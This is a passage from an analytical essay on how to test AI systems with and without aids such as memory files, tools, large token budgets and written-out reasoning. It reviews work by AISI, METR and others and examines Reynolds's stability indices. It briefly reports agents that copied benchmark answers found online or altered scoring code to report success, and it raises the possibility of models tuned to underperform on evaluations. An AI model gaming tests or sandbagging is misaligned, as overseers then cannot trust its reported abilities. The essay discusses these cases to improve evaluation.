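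The usual answer is that Clark and Chalmers don't argue from the connection alone. Otto's notebook counts because its entries guide what he does as Inga's memories guide her, and a rock contains no addresses. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), Clark attributes much of the dispute to mutual misunderstanding. He argues that his critics' own theory doesn't rule out extended minds unless they add implausible claims to it. According to Adams and Aizawa, he also suggests that a general account of how information is stored, transformed and retrieved might cover both notebooks and brains. They reply that such an account may be possible, but that Clark hasn't supplied one. Among later papers, Piredda's *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (2017) defends the extended mind, and *Dissolving the Causal-Constitution Fallacy* argues that being part of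 a mind is something that unfolds over time.

The answer deals with the rock but only partly with the notebook. Adams and Aizawa point out that people form and recall memories in regular patterns, which a notebook doesn't obviously share. AI systems have a similar difference. A saved transcript keeps the exact words and takes up space in the context window, while training changes the weights and can affect how a model handles many other questions. That seems a good reason to measure the two separately. The requirement about meaning is harder to use. It isn't obvious that anything inside a language model meets it, and if nothing does, the requirement excludes the model along with its memory file.

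Resolving this debate wouldn't settle how to test AI. Clark and Chalmers accept that the brain's portable abilities are interesting in their own right. Otto's doctor would still test his memory without the notebook, but a friend wondering whether Otto would find the museum would want to know what he could do with the notebook.

### What a dangerous user would have

Someone judging whether an AI system is dangerous is in the friend's position. A criminal who uses the system to break into computers will leave its code interpreter on. A business considering an assistant also wants to know how the finished product behaves, with transcripts included.

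Testers therefore try to bring out the best performance a system can give, which is called elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes several techniques. Testers can connect the model to the Internet or a command line, generate many answers and pick the best, or write prompts that encourage the model to break a task into steps. They can also have several copies of the model criticize one another. The paper cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. When testers do too little of this and report less than the system can do, it is called under-elicitation.

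METR (2024), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, gives three reasons for testing an enhanced version of a model. A thief, or anyone if the developer publishes the weights, could train the model further. If many people use the model, some will find prompts and tools that the testers didn't think of. And a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability, which is harder to do when testers actively try to bring that ability out.

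METR's minimum equipment for a model under test includes a chain of thought, a command line and some way of managing long tasks despite a limited context window. METR wants the last of these in the test because it works around a weakness.

Testers then have to decide what to do about the failures that remain. METR calls a failure "spurious" if it has an easy fix that works on nearly any task, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions or a refusal that a little more training would remove. Testers should fix these failures or count the attempts as successes. A failure is "real" if it has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. METR also allows for tradeoffs, in which a fix for one task may cause trouble on another. It described this approach as informed guesswork, and had not yet used it in a full evaluation or checked that failures really fall into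 these groups.

AI companies now commonly aim to test models in ways that don't underestimate what they can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the companies' policies for handling dangerous capabilities and lists this aim among the shared elements.

Testing the model alone can also mislead people about how a system will behave. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, a 2026 paper, criticizes researchers who ask a model what it would do and then draw conclusions about an agent built around it. The agent has different inputs and outputs, interacts with its surroundings and processes information differently. A model asked about deleting files may be in a very different situation from an agent that has found the files and can delete them. The paper calls its evidence preliminary and leaves open how large the problem is.

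Testers have to say whose system they are testing, because "the whole system" can mean different things to different testers. METR recommends testing the best-performing version available, which suits someone looking for danger but could lead a business to overestimate the product it is buying. AISI also considers what attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power could do.

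### A capability that testers could have missed

A test can miss what a model is able to do if the tester stops the model too early. In AISI's test The Last Ones, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated computer network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and testers usually limit how many a model may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have reported, accurately but misleadingly, that no model had succeeded.

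AISI and the security company Irregular found the same pattern on a set of shorter hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Attempts with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which a serious attacker could easily afford.

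The models also needed help to use these budgets, because such long attempts overflow the context window. AISI's software summarized the earlier history so that the model could keep going. Hendrycks and colleagues might well call this a contortion, since it makes up for a limited ability to retain information. But an attack on a real network is just as harmful if the attacker relied on summaries.

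Restrictive tests can also distort forecasts. AISI estimates how long a hacking task can be, in human working time, before a model's chance of success falls below 80%. For one recent model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. Across models released over the past year, the trend in these estimates was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. Workarounds may lead forecasters to expect AGI too soon, but relying on tightly limited tests could lead them to expect it too late.

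Giving a model more computation doesn't always raise its score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Larger budgets helped substantially in hacking, advanced mathematics and some other areas, but on HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suspects that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work. In the hacking tests, the software notified models when they had succeeded. Outside such tests, attackers can often see whether an attack has worked, while doctors may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

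### Scaffolding that nobody has built

If the harness is part of the system, then lacking the right one is a weakness of the system. Benjamin Todd makes this point in *Do we already have AGI?*, in response to people who say that AI already has the raw intelligence for AGI and lacks only the right scaffolding. He argues that even if they're right, building the scaffolding is a large part of the challenge, and AGI doesn't exist until someone has done it. He also doubts that only scaffolding is missing, because some of the gaps look to him like gaps in raw skill. When he wrote the essay, around the release of GPT-5.4, he thought AI was still worse than almost everyone at jobs lasting more than a couple of days, such as organizing a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

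This demand for consistency is fair. Someone who says the assistant has a memory because it has saved transcripts can't also say a model has one because engineers could someday save transcripts for it. Todd expected GPT-5.4 in a good harness to do better than GPT-5 on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, especially on memory, but he doubted it would reach 100%.

Elicitation is mostly compatible with Todd's argument because the two address different questions. Todd asks what exists today, while METR asks what someone could soon achieve with moderate effort, so it wants testers to estimate what a model could do with improvements they haven't made. On METR's account, a failure that a few lines of code would fix shouldn't reassure anyone about a dangerous model. But if the ideal tools would take a lot of work to build or even to identify, METR counts the failure as real. For example, the hope that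 someone will eventually invent a harness for month-long projects doesn't show that a model can complete them.

### Why a system succeeded

A tester who has only the whole system's score can't tell why the system succeeded. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes agents meant to answer factual questions by researching them online. Some found the test in a public repository, noted in their reasoning that it was a benchmark, and copied the answers. Those agents would do much worse on a question whose answer nobody had posted. Other agents altered the scoring code so that it reported success. The paper recommends reading the logs, the records of what an agent did, because an agent that copied an answer can get the same score as one that worked it out.

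Even a genuine success can be hard to attribute to the model or the scaffold. AISI says it can't precisely separate their contributions to its hacking results. But its comparisons suggest that the ability to use a large budget depends partly on the model, since newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones did with the same type of scaffold.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a stronger model builds the harness for a weaker one. One test was BigToM, a set of short stories with questions about what the characters believe or will do. The best harnesses turned much of the necessary reasoning into explicit rules and procedures for the weaker model to follow. The weaker model's BigToM score therefore doesn't show how well it understands people, or how it would do on stories for which the stronger model had written no rules. The paper proposes using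 the results to grade the stronger model on how well it prepares the weaker one.

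## The case for testing with and without aids and comparing

A tester who can't decide whether to let the assistant use its saved transcripts can run the test both with and without them. Engineers call this an ablation, which means removing one part of a system and measuring what changes. The difference between the two scores shows how much the transcripts contribute.

Interpreting a gap is harder. If a model does slightly worse at arithmetic without a calculator, few people would say the calculator had been hiding anything. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Brett Reynolds, of Humber Polytechnic and the University of Toronto, proposes a way to tell harmless gaps from worrying ones. He calls an aid "compensation" if it extends an ability the system already has, and "contortion" if it replaces one the system lacks.

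### Three runs of the same test

Reynolds thinks an AI system should still function when an aid breaks, only less efficiently, as a person can after losing her notebook or calculator.

The theory behind this comes from the philosophy of science, where a homeostatic property cluster is a set of properties that tend to occur together because something keeps them together. Members of a species, for example, share many traits because they interbreed and have common ancestors, although individuals vary. Reynolds thinks general intelligence is a cluster of abilities plus the mechanisms that hold them together under strain. A tester should therefore put the system under strain and see which abilities remain.

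His protocol has three conditions, which he illustrates with retrieval scores for two invented systems. System A keeps facts in a very long context window, while System B looks them up with RAG.

| Condition | What the tester does | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full aids | Leaves everything on | 80% | 80% |
| Degraded aids | For example, corrupts or removes 30% of the database, cuts the context window to 20% of its maximum, or substitutes weaker tools | 45% | 70% |
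| No aids | Starts a clean session with minimal context, no retrieval and no tools | 20% | 65% |

A test with full aids doesn't distinguish the two systems. Without the aids, System A loses three-quarters of its score and System B loses less than a fifth. Reynolds calls A's aid a contortion and B's aid compensation.

All of these numbers, including the thresholds below, are illustrative. Reynolds reports no tests of real models, and he says researchers will have to set the thresholds from data.

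| Measure | Compensation | Contortion |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in score | Less than 20 points at each step | More than 30 points when the aids are degraded, or near-total collapse when they are removed |
| Profile stability (0 to 1) | Above 0.7 | Below 0.5 |
| Durable learning (0 to 1) | Within 20% of its normal value when the aids are degraded | Near 0 |

A fall of 20 to 30 points when the aids are degraded belongs to neither class. This is a problem because clear cases, as well as doubtful ones, can fall in that range. For example, a system might copy every answer from its database and be unable to answer any question without it. If the tester deletes 30% of the entries and the questions are spread evenly over them, the system loses 30% of its correct answers, and its score falls 24 points, from 80% to 56%. Only the run with no aids, in which the system scores about zero, shows that it depends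 entirely on the database.

Measuring drops in percentage points also produces odd results. A system that goes from 80% to 61% to 42% passes the test for compensation because it loses 19 points at each step. One that goes from 80% to 49% and stays there counts as a contortion, even though its unaided score is higher.

Reynolds gives different cut-offs later in the paper. He predicts that switching off RAG will lower the score by less than 10 points if RAG is compensation and by more than 30 if it is a contortion. System B, his own example of compensation, loses 15. The numbers are made up, so the mismatch shouldn't be given too much weight, but it does show that the protocol is far from usable as a pass mark.

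In the degraded condition, a model can fall back on its own knowledge if a database entry is missing, but it may repeat the error if an entry is corrupted. A model that tends to accept what the database returns could therefore do worse with a corrupted database than with none at all, and the scores would no longer fall in the order a tester would expect from the protocol. Testing missing and corrupted entries separately would help.

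Removing an aid can also lower a score for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Suppose a model has been trained to send every sum to a code interpreter. Without the interpreter, it might keep trying to call it, or might guess at a sum that it could have worked out step by step. The lower score would partly reflect the model's habit of using the interpreter. This is an argument rather than a finding, but testers could check it by telling the model which tools are missing or giving it some practice without them. If its score recovers, the model already had the ability.

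### Whether the profile keeps its shape

Taking away an aid may affect several abilities at once. Reynolds therefore proposes a Profile Stability Index, or pCSI, to measure whether a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses survives a change in conditions. The tester runs the tests for all ten abilities, then removes an aid, waits a few days or rewords the questions, and runs them all again. The correlation r between the old scores and the new ones is 1 if the pattern is intact, 0 if there is no relation between them, and −1 if the pattern has turned upside down. The index rescales the average correlation, r̄, to run from 0 to 1:

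pCSI = (1 + r̄) / 2

(Reynolds averages the correlations with a standard correction, Fisher's transformation. The tester takes the inverse hyperbolic tangent of each r, averages the results and converts the average back.)

The formula gives 0.5 when r̄ is 0, which means the old pattern of abilities has already gone, though he describes a value near 0.5 as only halfway to random reorganization. He counts a value below 0.5 as a sign of a contortion, but that requires a negative correlation, so the system's strong abilities must tend to become its weak ones. For a value below 0.3, which he calls highly brittle, the correlation has to be under −0.4. Few systems are likely to reverse their strengths and weaknesses when they lose a tool such as a search engine.

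The index can stay high even when removing the aids reduces some scores to zero. Reynolds gives an invented profile in which memory storage scores 45, memory retrieval scores 50 and the other eight abilities score between 60 and 90. If removing the aids reduced both memory scores to zero and changed nothing else, the correlation would still be 0.93. The pCSI would then be 0.96, well inside the range he calls robust. The index falls so little because memory was already the weakest part of the profile.

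Now suppose the aids had been hiding the weakness, so that storage and retrieval both scored 80 with them, but storage scored 0 and retrieval scored 20 without them. The correlation falls to about 0.06, but the pCSI is still 0.53. Without the aids, the system loses all of its storage and three-quarters of its retrieval, yet its pCSI is still above the cut-off for collapse. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 would count this case as a collapse, but not the previous one.

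A correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, so it would be unchanged if every score fell by half. Reynolds therefore asks testers to also report the average score after the change divided by the average before it. For the system that lost most of its memory, that ratio is 62/76, or 0.82, which doesn't look alarming either. But anyone who saw the two lists of ten scores side by side would spot the problem immediately.

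### What the system still knows next week

The Durable Learning Index, or dCSI, measures how much a system remembers of what testers teach it. They teach it a set of facts and procedures, test it at once, and test it again after 24, 72 and 168 hours:

dCSI = average over all items and delays of min(1, later score / initial score)

If a system scores 0.8 on an item just after the lesson, and then 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 on later tests, it has kept 100%, 50% and 25% of what it learned, so its index for that item is 0.58. The cap at 1 stops a system from earning extra credit by improving between tests.

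Each later test takes place in a fresh session with no tools and nothing carried over. An assistant that wrote "her mother must avoid salt" in a file can't open the file, so it scores zero. So does any other system whose memory is external, however well that memory works. This is reasonable if the tester wants to know whether the model itself has stored anything. But testers can't use the index to decide whether a memory file is compensation or contortion, because its rules exclude external memory from the start.

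The index can also be misleading about other aids. Reynolds lists a dCSI near zero as a mark of a contorted aid, but any model whose weights stay fixed between sessions will have a dCSI near zero. A calculator attached to such a model would therefore show a mark of contortion, even though it has nothing to do with memory. System B must also be more than a model with RAG, because Reynolds gives it a dCSI of 0.74, which it could reach only by storing new information in some form that isn't an aid.

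The items have to be new to the model, or the index will be too high. If a model would score 0.5 on a question without a lesson and scores 0.9 just after one, it can forget the whole lesson and still get an index of 0.56.

A delay alone doesn't change a model with fixed weights, so the model should do as well on self-contained puzzles after the delay as before it. Reynolds imagines a system that scores 70% on reasoning and then 30% on similar problems in a new session a day later. That could happen if the higher score depended on something in the old session. He also predicts that models with poor durable learning will lose more of their reasoning ability after a 72-hour delay than models with good durable learning. He says he would give up the claimed link between learning and reasoning if this prediction failed, and it probably will fail for self-contained puzzles.

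Reynolds is less neutral about the two scores than his protocol suggests, because he wants regulators to score systems with degraded or minimal aids. If a system gets 90% with contorted aids and 45% without them, he would credit it with 45%. This may be right for judging how close the model is to AGI, but it discards the 90% score, which is the one that matters to someone worried about misuse.

His proposed oversight rules make this worse. He takes the geometric mean of pCSI, dCSI and a third index, which measures how well a model corrects mistakes over repeated attempts. Even the mildest level of oversight, extra monitoring, begins only when this combined value is above 0.75. A model with no durable learning would get about 0.01, even with 0.9 on both other indices. An expert hacking system that forgot everything overnight would therefore not get extra monitoring. Reynolds calls the thresholds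 templates, but changing them wouldn't solve the problem, which comes from requiring stability before oversight begins.

### The rule for human exams

Schools have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because some students take standard exams with an accommodation, such as large print, extra time or someone to read the questions aloud. Large print in a mathematics exam removes an obstacle that has nothing to do with mathematics. But an accommodation that would help everyone is unfair if only some students get it.

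Researchers therefore compare students who need an accommodation with students who don't. Under the "interaction hypothesis", a fair accommodation raises scores only for the students who need it. A weaker rule, "differential boost", requires only that it help those students more. Suppose extra time raises scores from 50 to 62 for students with a disability and from 75 to 79 for other students. The gains are 12 and 4 points, so extra time meets the differential boost rule but not the interaction hypothesis.

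The evidence on real accommodations is mixed. Sireci, Li and Scarpati's 2003 review, *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, found more than 150 papers, but only 38 studies analysed data on the effects. Of these, 21 were experiments with random assignment. The National Academies' *Keeping Score for All* (2004) used the review, which its committee had commissioned. The studies did not support consistent conclusions, partly because the accommodations and the students varied so much. The clearest pattern was that extra time helped students with disabilities more than it helped others. Because others sometimes gained as well, Sireci and colleagues proposed revising the strict hypothesis that accommodations help only students with disabilities.

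They also describe two earlier reviews. Tindal and Fuchs found that Braille, large print and reading mathematics tests aloud seemed to help only students with disabilities, while letting students mark answers in the test booklet helped neither group. Thompson, Blount and Thurlow found at least four studies showing benefits from each of three accommodations: extra time, reading aloud and taking the test on a computer. They also found studies of each that showed no significant effect.

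Even the finding about extra time has exceptions. The *Accommodations Toolkit*, a later research summary, lists four studies in which extra time had similar effects on students with and without disabilities. NCEO, a US research centre on educational testing, counted only six studies from 2024 that measured how accommodations affected scores, and only three of those compared the two groups.

The rule doesn't seem to be in common use for AI, although there are related proposals. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) suggests borrowing differential item functioning, a method for finding questions that are harder for one group than for another of equal ability. Researchers could use it to check whether a question works the same way for people and AI systems, but this would test the question, not an aid. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) agrees with Burnell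 and colleagues that people and models should normally face the same conditions, but accommodations show that identical conditions can sometimes be unfair.

To apply the rule to an aid, a researcher could give the same aid to models that do well on an ability without help and to models that do badly. The aid would pass if only the weak models improved, but so would a contortion. A calculator in an arithmetic test helps people who can't do arithmetic far more than people who can, which is why teachers ban it. Similarly, a memory file would help models that have no memory more than a model that already remembered everything.

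The rule works in schools because the testers have already decided that the disability is irrelevant to what the exam measures. That decision has to come first because the gain in points may be the same whether or not an aid is fair. For a model that can't process images, a written description of a geometry diagram is a fair accommodation in a test of geometry but a contortion in a test of vision.

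Sireci similarly recommends that human exam designers define precisely what the test measures and then ask experts how an accommodation affects it, according to a summary from NAGB, the board that oversees the US national school assessments. The summary also mentions treating accommodated and standard results as separate scores. For AI, that would mean publishing the aided and unaided scores side by side.

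### Profiles instead of totals

Two totals, one with the aid and one without, can still hide which ability the aid has boosted. Reynolds tries to improve the total by giving more weight to abilities that seem more central to human intelligence. He objects that equal weights understate a complete lack of memory storage, but his own illustrative weights cut storage from 10% to 7%, because he splits the weight for memory between storage and retrieval. These weights raise GPT-5's score from 57 to about 64, even though the scheme was meant partly to expose missing memory.

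Publishing the profile avoids the argument over weights, but readers still need a way to compare a memory score with a mathematics score. In the Google DeepMind preprint *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) use human performance as the common scale. They subtract the average human score on a task from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The result, z, is 0 for average human performance and 1 for a score one standard deviation above it. They suggest limiting z to a range such as −3 to 3 so that one extreme result doesn't outweigh the others.

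Their "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of a model's own z-scores:

J = √((1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄)²)

Here N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the model's average z-score. J is 0 if the model is the same distance above or below people on every task, so a uniformly bad model counts as perfectly smooth. The preprint works through an example with two Gemini models on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

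| | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20, z = 1.99 | 14.25, z = 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% (22.8) | 41%, z = −1.02 | 75%, z = 0.47 |
| Average z | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks and less jagged, because it improved most where it was weak. Morris and colleagues offer this comparison only to illustrate the method. With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores. The comparison groups also differ, since the mathematics baseline comes from experts. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably look better at mathematics and therefore more jagged.

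The preprint mainly compares models without tools to people without tools, but it suggests that measuring the whole system could also be useful. The difference between the two measurements could help reveal contortions. For example, a model that is one standard deviation above people on nine abilities and three below on memory storage has a jaggedness index of 1.2. If a memory file raises storage to the level of the other nine, the index falls to 0. That smooth profile is accurate for the model with its file, but it would badly mislead anyone who took it for a profile of the model alone.

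Morris and colleagues also propose comparing the measured profile with the one users perceive. Users who see very high scores in a few areas may assume that a system is competent at everything else and trust it too much. The researchers concede that information about jaggedness might confuse people, and that the deployed system's profile may matter more in practice than the model's.

A profile is most useful alongside a description of the work. Prunty and colleagues asked employees to pick the five most important activities in their jobs and divide 100 points among the five mental abilities that each activity needed most. After quality checks, they had answers from 410 people. Planning, a weak area in their AI profiles, was among the abilities that received the most points for nearly every activity.

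Their simulations also give a statistical reason to prefer profiles. When they analysed simulated systems without a shared reference point, their estimates of each system's relative strengths and weaknesses had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values. For the overall level, the correlation was only 0.12, but it rose to 0.98 when they estimated all the systems on a common scale.

For each of their ten faculties, Burnell and colleagues propose reporting the percentage of people a system outperforms, based on a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They also want each estimate's uncertainty reported, since a poor prompt, a test that measures the wrong thing or randomness in the model's answers can change a score. Reporting it matters even more when comparing scores with and without aids, because the difference between two uncertain scores is usually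 more uncertain than either score.

They also doubt that testers will be able to keep separating a model from its aids. Companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and the parts may be hard to separate. An outside tester may be able to turn off web search in a chat assistant but not be able to tell what else the harness is adding to the prompt. In that case, only the developer could run the unaided half of the comparison.

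## Whether written-out reasoning is a workaround

To compare a system with and without its aids, a tester first has to decide what counts as an aid. Web search is easy to classify, but a chain of thought is much harder. The LessWrong post about the artificial pack accuses Hendrycks and colleagues of inconsistency because they count it as a workaround when a model searches for a fact it can't recall, but not when it writes out reasoning it can't do in its head. In the second case, the model is using its skill at reading and writing to make up for weak logic, which sounds a lot like a contortion.

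A fair part of the AGI Score may depend on whether written-out reasoning counts as a workaround. GPT-5 earned 17 of its 57 points for mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning, while GPT-4 earned 4 points in those areas. GPT-5 took the test in "Auto" mode, so it probably wrote out its reasoning for some of those items. The published score doesn't show how many of the 17 points it would have kept if it had answered at once.

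### Four ways to draw the line

Any rule that lets a model write out its reasoning should also make sense when applied to other kinds of help. The table applies four possible rules to a chain of thought, a calculator and a notes file that the harness loads into every session.

| Something is an aid if... | Chain of thought | Calculator | Notes file |
|---|---|---|---|
| it is outside the weights | Partly, since the text is outside but the weights produce every word | Yes | Yes, though the model may have written the notes |
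| engineers added it after training | No for current reasoning models; arguably yes for older ones that needed a special prompt | Yes, though training can teach a model when to use it | Yes, with the same exception |
| it costs a lot of computation | Yes, often thousands of extra tokens | No | Some, since the model rereads the notes in every session |
| an educated adult wouldn't use anything like it | No | No | No |

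Ruling out workarounds that use a lot of computation gives the oddest results. Hendrycks and colleagues do object to the computation that long contexts require, but this rule would allow a calculator and forbid a long chain of thought, which uses far more computation. The LessWrong post adds that training is itself a computation-heavy workaround, so by this rule every language model should score zero.

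Whether a behaviour was trained doesn't separate abilities from workarounds well either. Older models often reasoned in writing only when the prompt asked them to. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how adding a sentence such as "Please explain the answer with the reasoning" improves accuracy significantly with no further training. Developers now train reasoning models to write out their steps unprompted, so by that test the same behaviour would be an aid in an old model and an ability in a new one. That may be reasonable, since people also acquire abilities through practice. But developers can also train a model to search the web, and web search would then count as an ability, even though Hendrycks and colleagues object to it as a workaround.

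The standard is a well-educated adult, so it seems natural to allow whatever such an adult does. That rule would allow calculators and notebooks as well as working things out step by step.

A better test of whether something is a workaround is where the help comes from. A search engine supplies facts that other people wrote, and a calculator does the sum. In a chain of thought, every word comes from the model's own weights. A notes file is in between, because the model may have written the contents while other software stored them.

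An experiment in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) shows why it matters which model wrote the reasoning. Weaker models received part of a stronger model's chain of thought, and as little as the first 20% significantly improved their results on problems they had previously failed. The chain was plainly an aid here, even though it looked much like something the weaker models could have written.

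This rule still doesn't fully answer the objection, because a contortion can occur without outside help. Handling a long context is one of the model's own strengths, but Hendrycks and colleagues call it a contortion when it compensates for missing memory. So it also matters whether a chain of thought compensates for something the model lacks.

### What a model can do in one pass

Most of today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text through a stack of layers. To produce each token, the model runs its input through the whole stack once, in what is called a forward pass. The stack has the same number of layers however hard the question is. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer prompt gives the model more to do in parallel but doesn't add sequential steps. The model gets more sequential steps only by writing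 a token and reading it back as part of its input.

Suppose there are five cups with a ball under cup 1, and someone makes eight swaps.

| Cups swapped | 1 and 2 | 2 and 4 | 3 and 5 | 4 and 5 | 1 and 5 | 1 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball is now under | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

A toy model with three layers, each of which can follow one swap, can track the ball through only three swaps in a single pass. The ball is then under cup 4, and the model has to guess where it goes next. If the model writes down the ball's position after every swap, each pass has to follow only one more swap, and the model correctly ends at cup 2.

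A cleverer toy model could get further in one pass by merging neighbouring swaps. Together, the first two swaps move the contents of cup 1 to cup 4, those of cup 4 to cup 2, and those of cup 2 to cup 1. The first layer could merge the eight swaps into four rearrangements like this, the second could merge those into two, and the third could merge those into one. Each extra layer doubles the number of swaps the model can handle, so ten layers would be enough for a thousand. But for any fixed number of layers, some sequences will be too long. A model that writes down each position can keep going until it fills its context window.

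Many long tasks aren't like this. If the updates were deposits in a bank account, their order wouldn't matter, and a model could in principle add them together in a few layers.

### What the theorems prove

Researchers have formalized this picture in theorems about which problems a transformer can solve as the input gets longer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that which problems it can solve depends on how many steps the model writes. In the table, n is the length of the input.

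| Number of written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, a class called TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with very little working memory, a class called L |
| About n | All regular languages, which include any task of tracking a system with a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
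| A polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the class P, the usual theoretical definition of what a computer can solve efficiently |

A few written steps therefore add little. Merrill and Sabharwal found no specific reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar result for models that store numbers with a fixed number of digits, as real ones do. With T written steps, such a model can compute anything that a logic circuit with T gates can. Li, Liu and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. Modular addition, in which the total wraps around like the hours on a clock, needed no written steps. On the other three, which included combining permutations, the transformers needed only a few layers with a chain of thought. Without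 one, they either needed very many layers or failed altogether.

These results rest on assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal let numerical precision grow slowly with the length of the input. For their positive results, they also simplify attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out relevant parts of its input, and slightly modify how each layer rescales its numbers. The claim that a model can't track the cups without written steps depends on an unproved conjecture in complexity theory that most experts believe. The positive results show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

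The limits also apply to inputs of unlimited length, whereas real problems are short. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough to recognise any regular language in strings of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers in strings of up to about 440,000. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), Kurtulush calculates that a related limit, proved by Chen and colleagues in 2024, would apply to three ordinary open models only if the prompt's length in tokens were a number with more than 10³⁴ digits. The theorems establish that single-pass reasoning has a limit, but only experiments can show whether real models reach it on problems of ordinary size.

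### Taking the chain away

He and colleagues trained small transformers on a harder variant of the cup problem. It has 60 possible states instead of five, so a random guess is right about 1.7% of the time. Four-layer networks using a chain of thought that recorded every state were always right on sequences of up to 128 updates. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with meaningless text, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

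They also trained networks to answer without writing out their reasoning. Two layers could follow about 8 updates, four layers about 30, and eight about 110. The eight-layer network managed roughly what *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* guarantees for 32 layers, which suggests that the guarantee is conservative.

The theory doesn't fully explain why networks that learned to write down only some of the states did no better than guessing. A four-layer network can follow about 30 updates in a single pass, so it should be able to follow the updates between one written state and the next, at least when there are few of them. Training probably failed to find a method the network could have used.

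Kurtulush compared three small open language models on five standard tests, with and without written reasoning. Without it, the models had to answer within 32 tokens on most tests, 64 on competition mathematics and 256 on programming. With it, they could use up to 2,048 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and then with written reasoning.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
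|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics in words) | 13.8 → 73.6 | 23.1 → 91.1 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 4.7 → 63.3 | 16.8 → 84.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 68.8 → 71.3 | 74.1 → 78.7 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 82.2 → 85.5 | 90.5 → 90.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 51.8 → 61.0 | 74.4 → 45.7 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

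Written reasoning greatly improved results in mathematics but barely changed them in science or general knowledge. Kurtulush cites a 2025 meta-analysis of more than 100 papers, by Sprague and colleagues, that found much the same. On MMLU, 95% of the gain came from items where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

Kurtulush attributes the pattern to the number of sequential steps each test needs. That is plausible, but the classification of the tests is rough. A separate language model labelled the type of computation in individual questions, and its labels agreed poorly with the study's own. The programming results are also hard to explain. The smaller Qwen model lost almost 29 points on HumanEval when it reasoned first. Part of that loss may be an artefact, because HumanEval has only 164 problems and the scoring program took the longest block of code in each answer.

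Models might also do badly without written steps because they aren't used to answering that way, but an older experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Kurtulush reports that Cobbe and colleagues, who created GSM8K, trained a model to give only the final answer. It got 5.2% of the problems right, compared with 20.6% for a version that wrote out its steps.

Models trained to reason depend even more on their written-out reasoning. He et al. let four open reasoning models finish thinking, replaced the reasoning with filler, and forced them to answer immediately. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the models' scores fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. On the 2024 AIME, a harder mathematics contest, the score of the largest model, Qwen3-32B, fell by 82 points to near zero.

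He and colleagues treat the score a model keeps when its chain is replaced by filler as the share of problems it can solve without any serial computation. This goes too far, since a model with dozens of layers does a good deal of serial computation even without the chain. Reasoning models are also rarely trained to answer with filler, so the score may understate what they could learn to do.

Another of their experiments should be read with similar caution. They described the 60-state problem in words to several Qwen3 models. With a full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time after four updates and 29% after eight. Without one, no model got above 3%, but the models did equally badly on two easier versions that a single pass can solve in principle. Theory can't explain those failures, so the models either hadn't learned the method or couldn't use the long table of moves in the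 prompt.

The reasoning models did not seem to have worked out the answer early and then written a justification. When He and colleagues kept only the first half of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on the AIME problems, the model got 33% right, and the correct answer had already appeared in that half for 38%. With three-quarters of the reasoning, the figures were 60% and 68%. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain made almost no difference, presumably because the model could still find the sentence that contained the answer.

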